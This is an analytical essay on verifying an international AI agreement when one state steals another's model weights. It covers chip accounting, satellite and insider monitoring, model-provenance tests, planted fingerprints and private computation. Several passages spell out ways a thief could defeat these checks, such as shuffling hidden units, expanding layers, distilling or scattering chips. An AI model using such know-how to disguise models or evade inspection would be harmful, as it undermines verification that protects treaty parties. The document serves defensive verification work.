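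Stored weights resemble the virus much more than the uranium. A small sample is enough to make more, taking it leaves nothing missing at the source, and a forgotten copy can sit in storage for decades. In some ways weights are harder to control than smallpox. The virus needs a freezer and a specialized laboratory, and anyone who finds a suspicious vial can test its DNA, whereas an encrypted model looks like random data. Governments also agreed that almost nobody needs smallpox, so any third site is suspect, but a company may have good reasons to keep copies of its model in dozens of places. Stored weights are less dangerous in one respect, because they can do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips, while a vial of smallpox could start an epidemic wherever someone opened it.

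Since inspectors can't search for every copy of a model after it leaks, another approach is to stop copies from leaving the data center. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe a precedent from missile control in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. This was feasible because a missile can't be moved without a truck, whereas guards at a data center would have to find a memory card on one of hundreds of employees. Missing one card would be enough for a model to get out. Guards also can't do anything about models that leaked before they arrived.

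### Counting the chips instead

Chips are more like uranium. Only a few companies make them, and each chip can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can compare the number sold with the number declared. If they could account for every chip, B might still have A's model on a drive but would have nowhere to run it unobserved.

The most detailed public estimate of how many chips would escape detection comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the US and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both sides can inspect, and to control where new chips go. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how they would find the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Officials would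 trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project expects these methods to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The AI Futures Project also gives a much lower figure for what would be left, 0.1 percent. This is the optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence range, which runs from 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The range is for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert if it began a year before the deal and the US did its own part competently, whereas the 98.5 percent is the share of chips that the two countries could find. The range counts only what China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence, so the US might strongly suspect a diversion but be unable to prove it. If the two countries found 98.5 percent of chips, the remaining 1.5 percent would be close to the pessimistic end of the range, which suggests that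 both figures come from the same analysis.

*Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5 percent to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another, and these imply very different amounts of hidden computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It puts this at about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's, so China would have had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power. Hiding 1.5 percent of China's chips would then mean hiding only about 0.14 percent of the world's, which is near the optimistic end of the range.

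The same figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, estimated it at more than 15 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If growth has continued at that rate since the end of 2025, the stock is now about 50 million.

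The number of copies that hidden chips could run then depends on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them could just hold A's model at one byte per weight. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so each copy would take two servers, or 16 chips, which would leave some 280 gigabytes for working data. An H100-equivalent is a measure of speed, but the newer B200 chip has a little over twice the speed and memory of an H100, so the figure of 16 H100-equivalents per copy roughly holds for it too. Epoch AI lists a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

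| Chips left unmonitored | H100-equivalents | Copies of A's model | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of the world's | 50,000 | about 3,100 | about 80 megawatts |
| 1.5 percent of China's | about 68,000 | about 4,200 | about 110 megawatts |
| 1.5 percent of the world's | 750,000 | about 47,000 | about 1.2 gigawatts |

Each copy can also work on many requests at once. If a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier estimate of leaks through a gateway, and each AI agent uses 50 tokens a second, even the smallest of these hidden stocks could run two million agents simultaneously. This is an upper estimate, because a model that used all its weights for every token would be much slower. But B might need only a few hundred agents to do serious harm.

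The 0.1 percent is also enough for a large training run. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. B would ordinarily have to put them in one place with fast connections between them, or else make low-communication training work at that scale. If B only wanted to run A's model, it could scatter the same chips across 3,000 buildings, with two servers in each.

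The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will go unaccounted for, because it expects a secret program with so few chips to progress slowly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a program with 1.5 percent of the computing power would need more than ten years to reach an explosive growth in AI capabilities that gave it a decisive advantage. That makes sense for a program that has to develop its own models, but one that started with a stolen frontier model could skip part of the work, and the safe period might be considerably shorter. To prevent such thefts, the plan calls for data connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and for searching people for USB drives. The missing chips will also matter more over time, since better algorithms should let the same hardware do more.

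### How well chip tracking works so far

Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of whether 98.5 percent is realistic. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but about 3 percent of the world's computing power was smuggled in anyway, twice the 1.5 percent that the AI Futures Project expects to lose. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the smuggled total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

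One case in the study resembles a failed material balance. According to press reports, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly proved what happened to the other 50,000. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and the study treats the chips' diversion to China as an allegation. But 50,000 chips, many faster than an H100, would exceed the 0.1 percent in the table.

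The methods used to smuggle AI chips are simple. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, describes sellers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys (CNAS 2025).

This record probably makes tracking under a treaty look worse than it would be. The US enforces export controls against buyers in a country whose government has no duty to help, and selling the restricted chips isn't illegal within China. Under Plan A, both governments would order companies to open their records and would have auditors in the chip factories. Many smuggled chips may also be running in ordinary data centers, which China could declare. But a government that wanted to cheat would have far better tools than a smuggler. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one participant argued that the US and Chinese governments could probably build secret projects with more computing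 power and knowledge than anyone else.

### Satellites, power and public records

A hidden stock of 50,000 H100s is easy to spot if B keeps it in one place. It would draw 80 megawatts, enough for about 65,000 American homes, and would need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. If B spread the chips over 100 sites, each would draw about 800 kilowatts, which is normal for a large office building or an ordinary server room. A single copy of A's model on two servers needs about 25 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 homes. An analyst could not tell the building that housed them from its neighbors in satellite images, and a grid operator would have little reason to ask about it.

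Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large AI computing systems built since 2019, and estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Governments with access to sales records should do much better, but an outside group would start with a list that omits most of the world's large systems.

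Public sources are still worth collecting because they can contradict a declaration. The IAEA compares what states tell it with its own inspection results and any other information it can find. According to Krawec, its software gathers news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day sorting the entries for their countries. Krawec proposes a similar database for AI, with model releases, patents and shipping data, and rates it as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec considers a compulsory inventory of data center hardware much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand one. That inventory would include storage drives but wouldn't show what is stored on them.

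A treaty organization could also monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services continuously, and inspect wherever something looked wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend this after studying 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically because countries rarely demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. This would help find a hidden data center that shows up in power or export data, but two servers in an office basement would be unlikely to trigger an inspection.

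### People who know

Some of B's own people will know about anything it hides. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose any kind of violation. These layers need little new technology, so an agreement could start using them sooner than most of the devices in the previous sections.

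The success of these methods depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If, for illustration, each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year, a hidden data center with 500 informed staff would have a 99 percent chance of exposure in that time. The chance would be just under 10 percent for a stolen model on a few servers that ten people know about, and about 2 percent for a drive in a safe that two people know about. The real chances are probably lower, because B would choose loyal people and could threaten their families. Baker and colleagues also doubt that these methods would reliably detect small-scale use.

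Inspectors may also fail to interview the right people. Suppose B has 10,000 AI specialists, and ten of them know about the stolen model. If inspectors interview 500 specialists at random, they have about a 40 percent chance of meeting at least one of the ten, who would then have to make a mistake or decide to talk. B could also give the job to military hackers who aren't on any list of AI specialists. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

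State A's intelligence agencies can recruit a source, intercept messages or break into B's networks without B's consent and without waiting for someone to volunteer information. If A already knows of the theft, its agencies know what to look for. They could even find a file that no chip is running, which none of the technical methods can do. But A may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing its sources, and those countries may not take A's word for it.

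Treaties can give some legal protection to monitoring by satellites and other national means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with this monitoring and seven that ban concealment from it. All were in bilateral agreements, so a multilateral AI treaty with such rules would have no precedent in their data.

Tips are often ambiguous. A source might report that B's navy has an unusually good AI system without knowing where it came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask B for an explanation, then focus inspections and interviews on the people and places named in the tip. If that doesn't resolve the question, the two sides could let more people examine B's records directly. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that B switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. But the verifier can enforce this only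 at sites it knows about, so a stolen model in an undeclared basement could keep running.

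## Recognizing a copied or altered model in another party's declaration

If State B steals State A's model, running it at a small undeclared site limits what B can do with it. B might prefer to declare the copy as its own work and run it openly on thousands of chips. Spot checks on outputs can't expose this lie, and neither can comparing hashes if B has altered the copy. Inspectors therefore need tests that can recognize an altered copy, in addition to checking B's training records.

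### Comparing weights

Developers start training from random weights. Two models trained on the same data with the same design but different starting weights may behave alike, yet their individual weights will have almost nothing in common. Further training usually shifts a copied model's weights only slightly, so most of the original pattern remains.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent, as they are if each model started from its own random numbers. The test compares hidden units, small processing elements that each have their own row of weights. A layer has thousands of them, in an arbitrary order. If two developers trained their models separately, unit 512 in one has no reason to resemble unit 512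 in the other. In a copy, it still will. The test works like this:

1. For one layer, calculate how similar each unit's weights in A's model are to each unit's weights in B's.
2. Pair up the units of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)], where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between two paired units.
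4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent.
5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

If B copied A's model, most units will pair with the unit in the same position and the correlation r will be close to 1, whereas if the models are unrelated, the pairing will be random and r will be close to 0. With 11,000 units in a layer, even a correlation of 0.05 would arise by chance less than once in ten million comparisons.

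Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-weight design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, several at the smallest number the software could represent, about 10^−308. One of the models, Llemma, derives from Meta's Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. For unrelated pairs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the false-match rate equals the threshold inspectors choose. At 0.1 percent, one unrelated pair in a thousand will match.

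B can easily defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units in each layer and moving their connections along with them. The model's answers stay the same, but r drops to about zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Many current models have two weight matrices in each layer that B would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the answers unchanged. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree for a shuffled copy, because both recover the same shuffle, but not for an unrelated model.

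The second test has no mathematically guaranteed false-match rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be. It still recognized a derived model after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 processing layers from scratch. It also worked on smaller models that Meta made by cutting pieces out of a larger one.

Newer methods need fewer resources but miss some cases. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weights that enter and leave each block of a network, which cancels out any shuffling, and then remove the part of the result that all trained models share. In tests on 45 pairs of small models (about 30 million weights per model), every fine-tuned, merged, pruned or compressed copy scored higher than every unrelated model. But the method only works if the two models have the same number of layers and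 the same width.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares a small sample of the weights and some summary statistics. In its main test, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. For one merged model, it estimated each parent's share to within about 0.01. However, it found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so B could disguise a copy the same way. Zhu and colleagues' second test should handle this better because it can compare any layer with any other. Another option is to compare how the models relate the words in a text to each other. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the similarity between a model and its pruned copy stayed above 0.98, even when the pruning was severe enough to defeat comparisons of weights.

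### Comparing answers

If B won't let anyone compare its weights, inspectors can still send prompts to its model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the tested model with control models it can't have come from. Suppose B's model agrees with A's on 60 percent of 3,000 prompts, and with each control model on at most 45 percent. That gap is about twelve times the typical sampling error, so the method would report a match.

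In a test on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights, 3,000 prompts were enough to find 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the reported matches were correct. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree gave similar results with only 500. Using more prompts found more derived models but also caused more false matches, because the test picked up faint similarities between unrelated models.

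Models can give similar answers because they share training data, even if neither was copied from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the answers of two models that a research group had trained separately on nearly the same text. They gave the same answer 79.8 percent of the time. One of them agreed less often, 77.1 percent of the time, with a fine-tuned version of itself. The method would have wrongly linked the two separate models, with a p-value of about one in 100,000. Rival AI developers also train on much of the same internet text, so this is a serious weakness in using the method to verify a treaty.

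Kuditipudi and colleagues test for the order of A's training data instead of its content. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a model assigns slightly higher probability to the text it was trained on last. A takes a random sample of passages from its training data and notes when each one was used in training. Inspectors then measure the probability B's model assigns to each passage, subtract the result for an unrelated reference model, and check whether the passages A used later score higher. A model that B trained independently should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same text.

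The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. With a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 passages give about 3.2 standard errors, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tests. A million passages give 10 standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance.

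The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for one family and at least a million for the other. The p-value was at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. The clearest misses were three small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting text. Testing a commercial model might cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. The test can also work if a service gives only text and no probabilities.

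A test of models' memory of their training order exposed a false statement of origin that nobody had been looking for. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, says its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicates. The test results strongly suggest that they used the version with duplicates.

If the accuser, A, is dishonest, it could abuse this test by measuring the probability B's model assigns to each passage, sorting the passages by that probability, and presenting the result as its own training order. To prevent this, A must have committed to the order before it had any access to B's model. The training-data commitments Cankaya proposes would serve this purpose.

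### Planted marks

State A could also prepare for theft by hiding a mark in its model. A common method is to train the model to give a secret response to a secret string of characters. If B's declared model gives the same response to that string, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A should commit to the string and the response in advance, because otherwise it could search B's model for odd behavior and claim to have planted it.

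Further training erases some marks. *DNF* (2026) reports that detection of one older type of mark fell to 0 percent after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while detection of another, IF, stayed at 100 percent. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), IF survived different fine-tuning only 0 to 40 percent of the time, while that paper's own mark always survived. Results for one model and one kind of retraining may therefore be weak evidence about others. Among newer designs, *KinGuard* (2026) reports almost 100 percent detection after model merging, and the marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived compression and, in most models, fine-tuning.

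A has to put a mark in the model before the theft, and testing for the mark can reveal it to B. If A sends the secret string to B's public service, B can see the string and block it or train the model to ignore it. A should therefore plant several marks and test for one at a time, ideally on a machine that B can't watch.

| Test | Further training | Compression and pruning | Merging | Deliberate disguise |
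|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Survives heavy retraining | Usually survives; changing the number of layers defeats some versions | Usually survives | Shuffling defeats simple versions; better ones resist it and some retraining |
| Next tokens | Misses 10 to 20 percent of derived models | Should survive if the answers change little | Weaker as the other parent's share grows | Weak, because B can train the model to answer differently |
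| Training order | Usually survives; less reliable for small or badly damaged models | Should survive if the answers change little | Probably survives averaging with sister models | Shuffling has no effect; very heavy retraining might work |
| Planted marks | Anything from total loss to full survival | Newer marks usually survive | Older marks often disappear | B can remove or block a mark that it discovers |

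### What a score of 0.927 proved

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret a similarity score. On June 30, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which suggested that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba. The group had measured how widely the weights in the attention part of each layer were spread. Across layers, the two models' measurements had a correlation of 0.927.

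Huawei's research lab replied that it had developed and trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI also pointed to the words "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which many licenses allow, but not that it reused weights.

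HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 for Huawei's Pangu model, which means little without a comparison and isn't the percentage of the model that was copied. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Pangu's score is well above that range, so the suspicion was reasonable. But the curves behind the score contain only a few dozen numbers per model and ignore each weight's position within a layer, so similar designs and training settings might also produce similar curves. The score also can't be used to determine which model came first or whether both came from a third. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and no neutral body was in a position to repeat it.

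In January 2026, a similar accusation in South Korea turned out to be wrong. The head of Sionic AI, a startup, claimed that Upstage, a competitor, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, citing 96.8 percent similarity between certain weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained that these weights are mostly positive and close together in every model, which makes any two sets look alike. If two unrelated sets both have an average m and a typical spread s, their expected similarity is about m² / (m² + s²). With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, the expected similarity is about 96 percent.

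Upstage settled the dispute by publishing its training logs and intermediate checkpoints, and its accuser apologized, as Newsspace (2026) reported. Parties to a treaty could settle such disputes the same way if they have to keep these records.

### Models trained on another model's answers

If B distills A's model, the new model starts from its own random weights, so none of A's weights carry over. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent, and in Thakur and Khoury's tests distilled models scored like unrelated ones. Similar answers are also weak evidence of theft, because B might have used a stolen copy of A's model as a teacher, sent millions of questions to A's public service, or collected web pages where other people had posted A's answers. The training-order test might find a faint trace, but Kuditipudi and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned and averaged models, not distilled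 ones.

B could therefore hide its use of a stolen model by having that model write training text for a new one, then deleting the stolen model. Unlike copying, this takes a training run. Suppose a trillion tokens were enough to train a new model with a trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and writing the text takes about two, so B would need roughly 8 × 10^24 operations. That is 8 percent of what A used, and slightly below a threshold of 10^25. Checks on training could catch the run if they used a lower threshold, but comparing inventories probably couldn't. The declaration's "trained on outputs of" line is still worth having, because hiding distillation would then require a false statement, which a whistleblower or a leaked document could expose.

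### Comparing models without showing them

Rival states won't send each other their weights for comparison. They could instead load the weights onto a neutral machine in a sealed room. The machine would confirm the hashes and report only "match" or "no match". Both sides would inspect it beforehand and watch as someone erased or destroyed its memory afterward. The results would reveal almost nothing, but the room would briefly hold both countries' best models, which would break Cankaya's rule that confidential data must stay in its own facility.

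With private computation, the weights can stay at home. The two sides exchange disguised numbers and learn only the result of a calculation. Say A wants to multiply its number, 3, by B's number, 5, without either side revealing its own:

1. A neutral helper gives A the random numbers 7 and 10, and gives B the numbers 2 and 4. The helper picks them so that 10 + 4 = 7 × 2.
2. A announces 3 − 7 = −4, and B announces 5 − 2 = 3.
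3. A calculates 10 + (7 × 3) + (−4 × 3) = 19. B calculates 4 + (2 × −4) = −4.
4. The two results add up to 15, which is 3 × 5.

In practice, the numbers wrap around at a large value, so the announced differences reveal nothing. A simple similarity score is a sum of such products. For a sample of 500,000 weights, each side would announce about 4 megabytes of numbers, which is easy. Comparing all the weights of two models with a trillion weights each would take terabytes, and pairing up hidden units would take far more work.

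Private computation doesn't stop B from lying about its input. B could enter random numbers to avoid a match. If the two sides learned the exact score, B could also enter a 1 followed by zeros and read off A's first weight. The calculation should therefore reveal only whether the score exceeds a threshold, and each side should have to prove that its input comes from the declared model.

The parties could meet the second condition by recording a fingerprint of each model when B declares it. B calculates this short summary of the weights by an agreed method, and the verifier's equipment in B's data center confirms that the fingerprint comes from the committed file. B then commits to it as well. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes per model, less than a millionth of the size of A's model. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint lets inspectors measure similarity even if B later deletes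 the file.

A thief who knows the fingerprinting method can disguise a model before declaring it, so the fingerprint should combine several methods, including one that shuffling doesn't affect. It should also include the model's answers to a few thousand prompts, which the verifier draws at random only after B has committed to the weights. Storing one next token for each of 3,000 prompts takes about 6 kilobytes. Fingerprints and private computation are better for routine checks, and the parties could keep the sealed room for unresolved cases.

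### Two hundred declared models

Inspectors could routinely compare all declared models and catch a theft that State A hadn't noticed, as long as State A had declared its own model. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. If the parties declare 200 models, there are 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2), and reading two 2-terabyte models for each pair, at a gigabyte per second, would take about two and a half years. Comparing fingerprints would require much less reading, since the fingerprints of all 200 models would fit in 300 megabytes.

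At a false-match rate of 0.1 percent, inspectors should expect about 20 false matches even if nobody has stolen anything. If B did steal one model and the test finds it, there will be about 21 matches, and any given match will have only about a 5 percent chance of being the stolen model.

To keep the chance of even one false match below 1 percent, inspectors would have to accept only matches with p-values below 0.01 / 19,900, or about 5 × 10^−7. Zhu and colleagues' first test can easily reach this threshold for an undisguised copy, and the training-order test reached it for most of the models in its trials. Methods that only compare a score with the scores of unrelated models can't reach it in practice. As Thakur and Khoury's formula implies, a comparison with n independent models can't give a p-value below 1 / (n + 1). A 0.1 percent threshold would take 999 such models, and this one would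 take about two million, far more than the number of frontier models that have been trained.

The accuracy figures for the next-token test would also be worse in this setting. Most models in Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection had a parent to find. In an inventory where almost all pairs are unrelated, a much larger share of the reported matches would be false.

Grouping the models into families would reduce the number of false matches. Suppose the 200 models belong to 20 families of ten. Inspectors would first test each of the 180 derived models against its declared parent, and a failure to match would be a warning sign. If B had listed A's model as a fine-tuned version of one of B's own, that model would fail this test. Inspectors would then compare only the 20 original models with each other. At the same rate, those 190 pairs would produce an average of 0.19 false matches. Grouping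 also prevents one mistake from producing many false matches, since a false match between two original models would probably recur in many of their versions.

Some true matches will be innocent because both parties built on the same public model, so inspectors should include public models in the comparison and check whether a declared parent model explains the match. When a model resembles several others, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to produce a short list that should include all its true relatives with a chosen probability. If a match remains unexplained, the similarity alone won't show which party copied the other. Dated commitments from the training run would show which party had the model first.

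## Whether the checks work when the theft is unknown

If State B has copied State A's model without A noticing, and nobody has told the inspectors about the theft, they will carry out only their routine checks. Whether those checks expose the copy depends mostly on what B does with it.

| What B does with the copy | What can expose it | What inspectors learn first | How it helps if A knows of the theft |
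|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it on declared chips without listing it | Any check that only listed models run | B ran an unlisted model | They can identify the model sooner |
| Lists it as its own work | Training records, or a comparison of all inventories | B lied about the model's origin, or two parties' models match | They know which model to compare first |
| Runs it on undeclared chips | Spies and insiders | B has hidden chips or a hidden model | Spies know what to look for |
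| Stores it for later | No inspection; possibly a spy or defector | Probably nothing | A can investigate who took it |
| Stole it before the first declarations, then lists it | A comparison of all inventories | Two models match, perhaps with no records to show who copied | Evidence of the theft may settle who copied |

### Running an unlisted model on declared chips

B takes its biggest risk by running the copy in a data center that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors there compare B's work with B's own list, so they need no information about A. Cankaya notes that deciding whether a new model belongs on a permitted list requires judgment, but checking a running model against the list does not.

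*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two other ways to check what is in a chip's memory. In one, the chip keeps a permanent log of each model's hash and when the chip loaded it. In the other, the verifier sends a random question that a chip can answer within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so B couldn't swap in the declared model after the question arrived. The verifier would question all of B's chips at once so that none could answer for another.

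Nobody has yet designed such a question, and a correct answer would show only that the declared model was present. The same rack could also hold A's model. The log would record both models unless B tampered with the chips, which takes unusual skills. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the US has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might therefore be able to identify most of a country's leading specialists and give them a chance to report tampering.

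An unlisted model could be stolen, but it could also be an experiment that somebody forgot to declare or a model that B trained in secret. If B runs an exact copy of A's model, the hash in the log will match A's entry. If B has altered the weights, inspectors will need the file to compare it with other parties' models. The agreement should therefore require B to preserve the contents of a rack as soon as an alarm goes off. A might first learn of the theft when the comparison produces a match. If B erases the file, inspectors may never learn whose model it was, but they can still hold B responsible for running an unlisted model and for destroying evidence.

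### Listing the copy as B's own work

If B declares the copy, reruns won't reveal the theft, because the declaration is false only about the model's history. The registry that Harack and colleagues describe would record who created each model and how much compute went into it, including the compute behind any earlier models it used. B would have to falsify both entries.

To test B's account, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors rerun parts of the training and compare the final hash with the hash of the model in use. But B could take A's weights, train them a little further and present only that last, genuine stretch, so inspectors have to check the whole training history.

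Say B presents 100 checkpoints and claims that the first came from random weights and each of the others from the one before. Somewhere in this chain there must be a jump to A's weights. If inspectors rerun five of the 100 stretches at random, they will use about 5 percent of the original training compute and have only a 5 percent chance of finding the jump. Comparing the weights of neighboring checkpoints would take much less compute. In a real run, neighbors usually resemble each other closely, but a model that B trained itself would look unrelated to A's. B might try to hide the jump by gradually blending the two models, but a blend of two unrelated models usually performs very badly, which inspectors could easily test.

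If B also stole A's checkpoints, the chain will be consistent. Inspectors will then need training-run verification, which means checking whether B's chips performed 10^26 operations in the months when B says it trained the model. An inventory can't replace this check.

B's employees can also contradict a false history. Baker and colleagues say that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and propose letting staff check the declarations about their own work. An employee would read the relevant records on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. Even someone who knows nothing of the theft might notice that the declared project never happened. B would need a large team willing to describe a training run that didn't take place, or a good explanation of why so few people remember it.

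Another clue is a model that performs better than its declared training would explain. Harack and colleagues suggest using small training runs to estimate how capable a model trained with a given algorithm should be. They want to catch developers who hide a model's abilities, but the same estimate could expose an implausibly good model. If B says it used 10^24 operations and its model performs like A's, which took 10^26, B has either found a much better algorithm or left something out of its declaration. Because the first is possible, the mismatch is only grounds for suspicion.

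Records of training data are less certain to help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about data generated by another model. They think that showing no training data came from distillation might require tracking the outputs of every large model, which is probably infeasible. They suggest that regulators set limits on the assumption that developers will use distillation.

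Inspectors can compare all the declared models with each other without relying on B's records, and a match can reveal the theft to everyone, including A. But if A exempted its military models from the inventory, a copy of one of them would match nothing. Even after a match, inspectors need A's dated training records to settle who copied whom.

### Using undeclared chips

If B runs the model on chips that inspectors don't know about, only intelligence agencies and insiders are likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues list many potential informants for a hidden data center: construction crews, guards, chip and power suppliers, finance and procurement staff, AI researchers, and officials. But B needs hardly any of these people to run a stolen model on a few servers, and it doesn't need a research team because the model is already trained.

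To help potential whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so B couldn't tell who had talked. But B could still keep employees who know about the theft off the visiting list. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower systems can work in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where B would probably put a stolen model.

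Scher and Thiergart also list human sources as a way to learn about secret AI projects. If a country uses a model widely, outsiders can estimate its abilities by observing its economic effects or testing it. A model that only B's intelligence service uses leaves much less public evidence.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap, spread large amounts of false information, and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. But B's counterintelligence service may also use AI, for example to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. It is hard to tell which side will gain more.

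Knowing about the theft would help A's agencies because they could start with the break-in. They might trace the hackers, find out who received the file, or search B's software for odd phrases and planted marks typical of A's model. Without that knowledge, they would have to notice that B had an unusually capable system and then work out where it came from.

Governments could also reduce the number of chips that can run an unlisted model. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting nearly all AI chips to approved models, and they estimated in 2024 that this would take two to six years. The restriction probably wouldn't work for a model that can run on consumer hardware, and B could keep using older chips that lack it.

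### Keeping it for later

No inspection will detect a copy on a drive in a safe, so B can wait to run it until the agreement collapses or B has built up enough hidden chips.

The best protection is that a stolen model loses much of its value once B can train or download a better one, although an old model may remain dangerous for some purposes. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a slow theft may take so long that the model is no longer valuable when the copy is complete. They estimate that their checks on outgoing responses would make theft through those responses at least 100 times slower. A copy that would have taken five days would then take more than 16 months, which would also give A much longer to notice.

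Inspectors may be able to detect B loading the file, depending on which chips B uses, but not if B waits until it has expelled them.

### Thefts before the first declaration

On the agreement's first day, every party will declare models that it trained before the agreement required any records. If B lists A's model among them, inspectors can't reject it just because B has no dated commitments from the training run, since honest developers may not have them either.

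If A lists its own copy, a comparison will flag the two models as a match, and each side may accuse the other of copying. A will probably still have checkpoints, chip records and emails from the project, and B will have trouble producing equally good evidence. But A may have lost its records, or B may have stolen them along with the weights. If A retired the model and didn't declare it, the comparison may find no match. First declarations should therefore include fingerprints of retired models.

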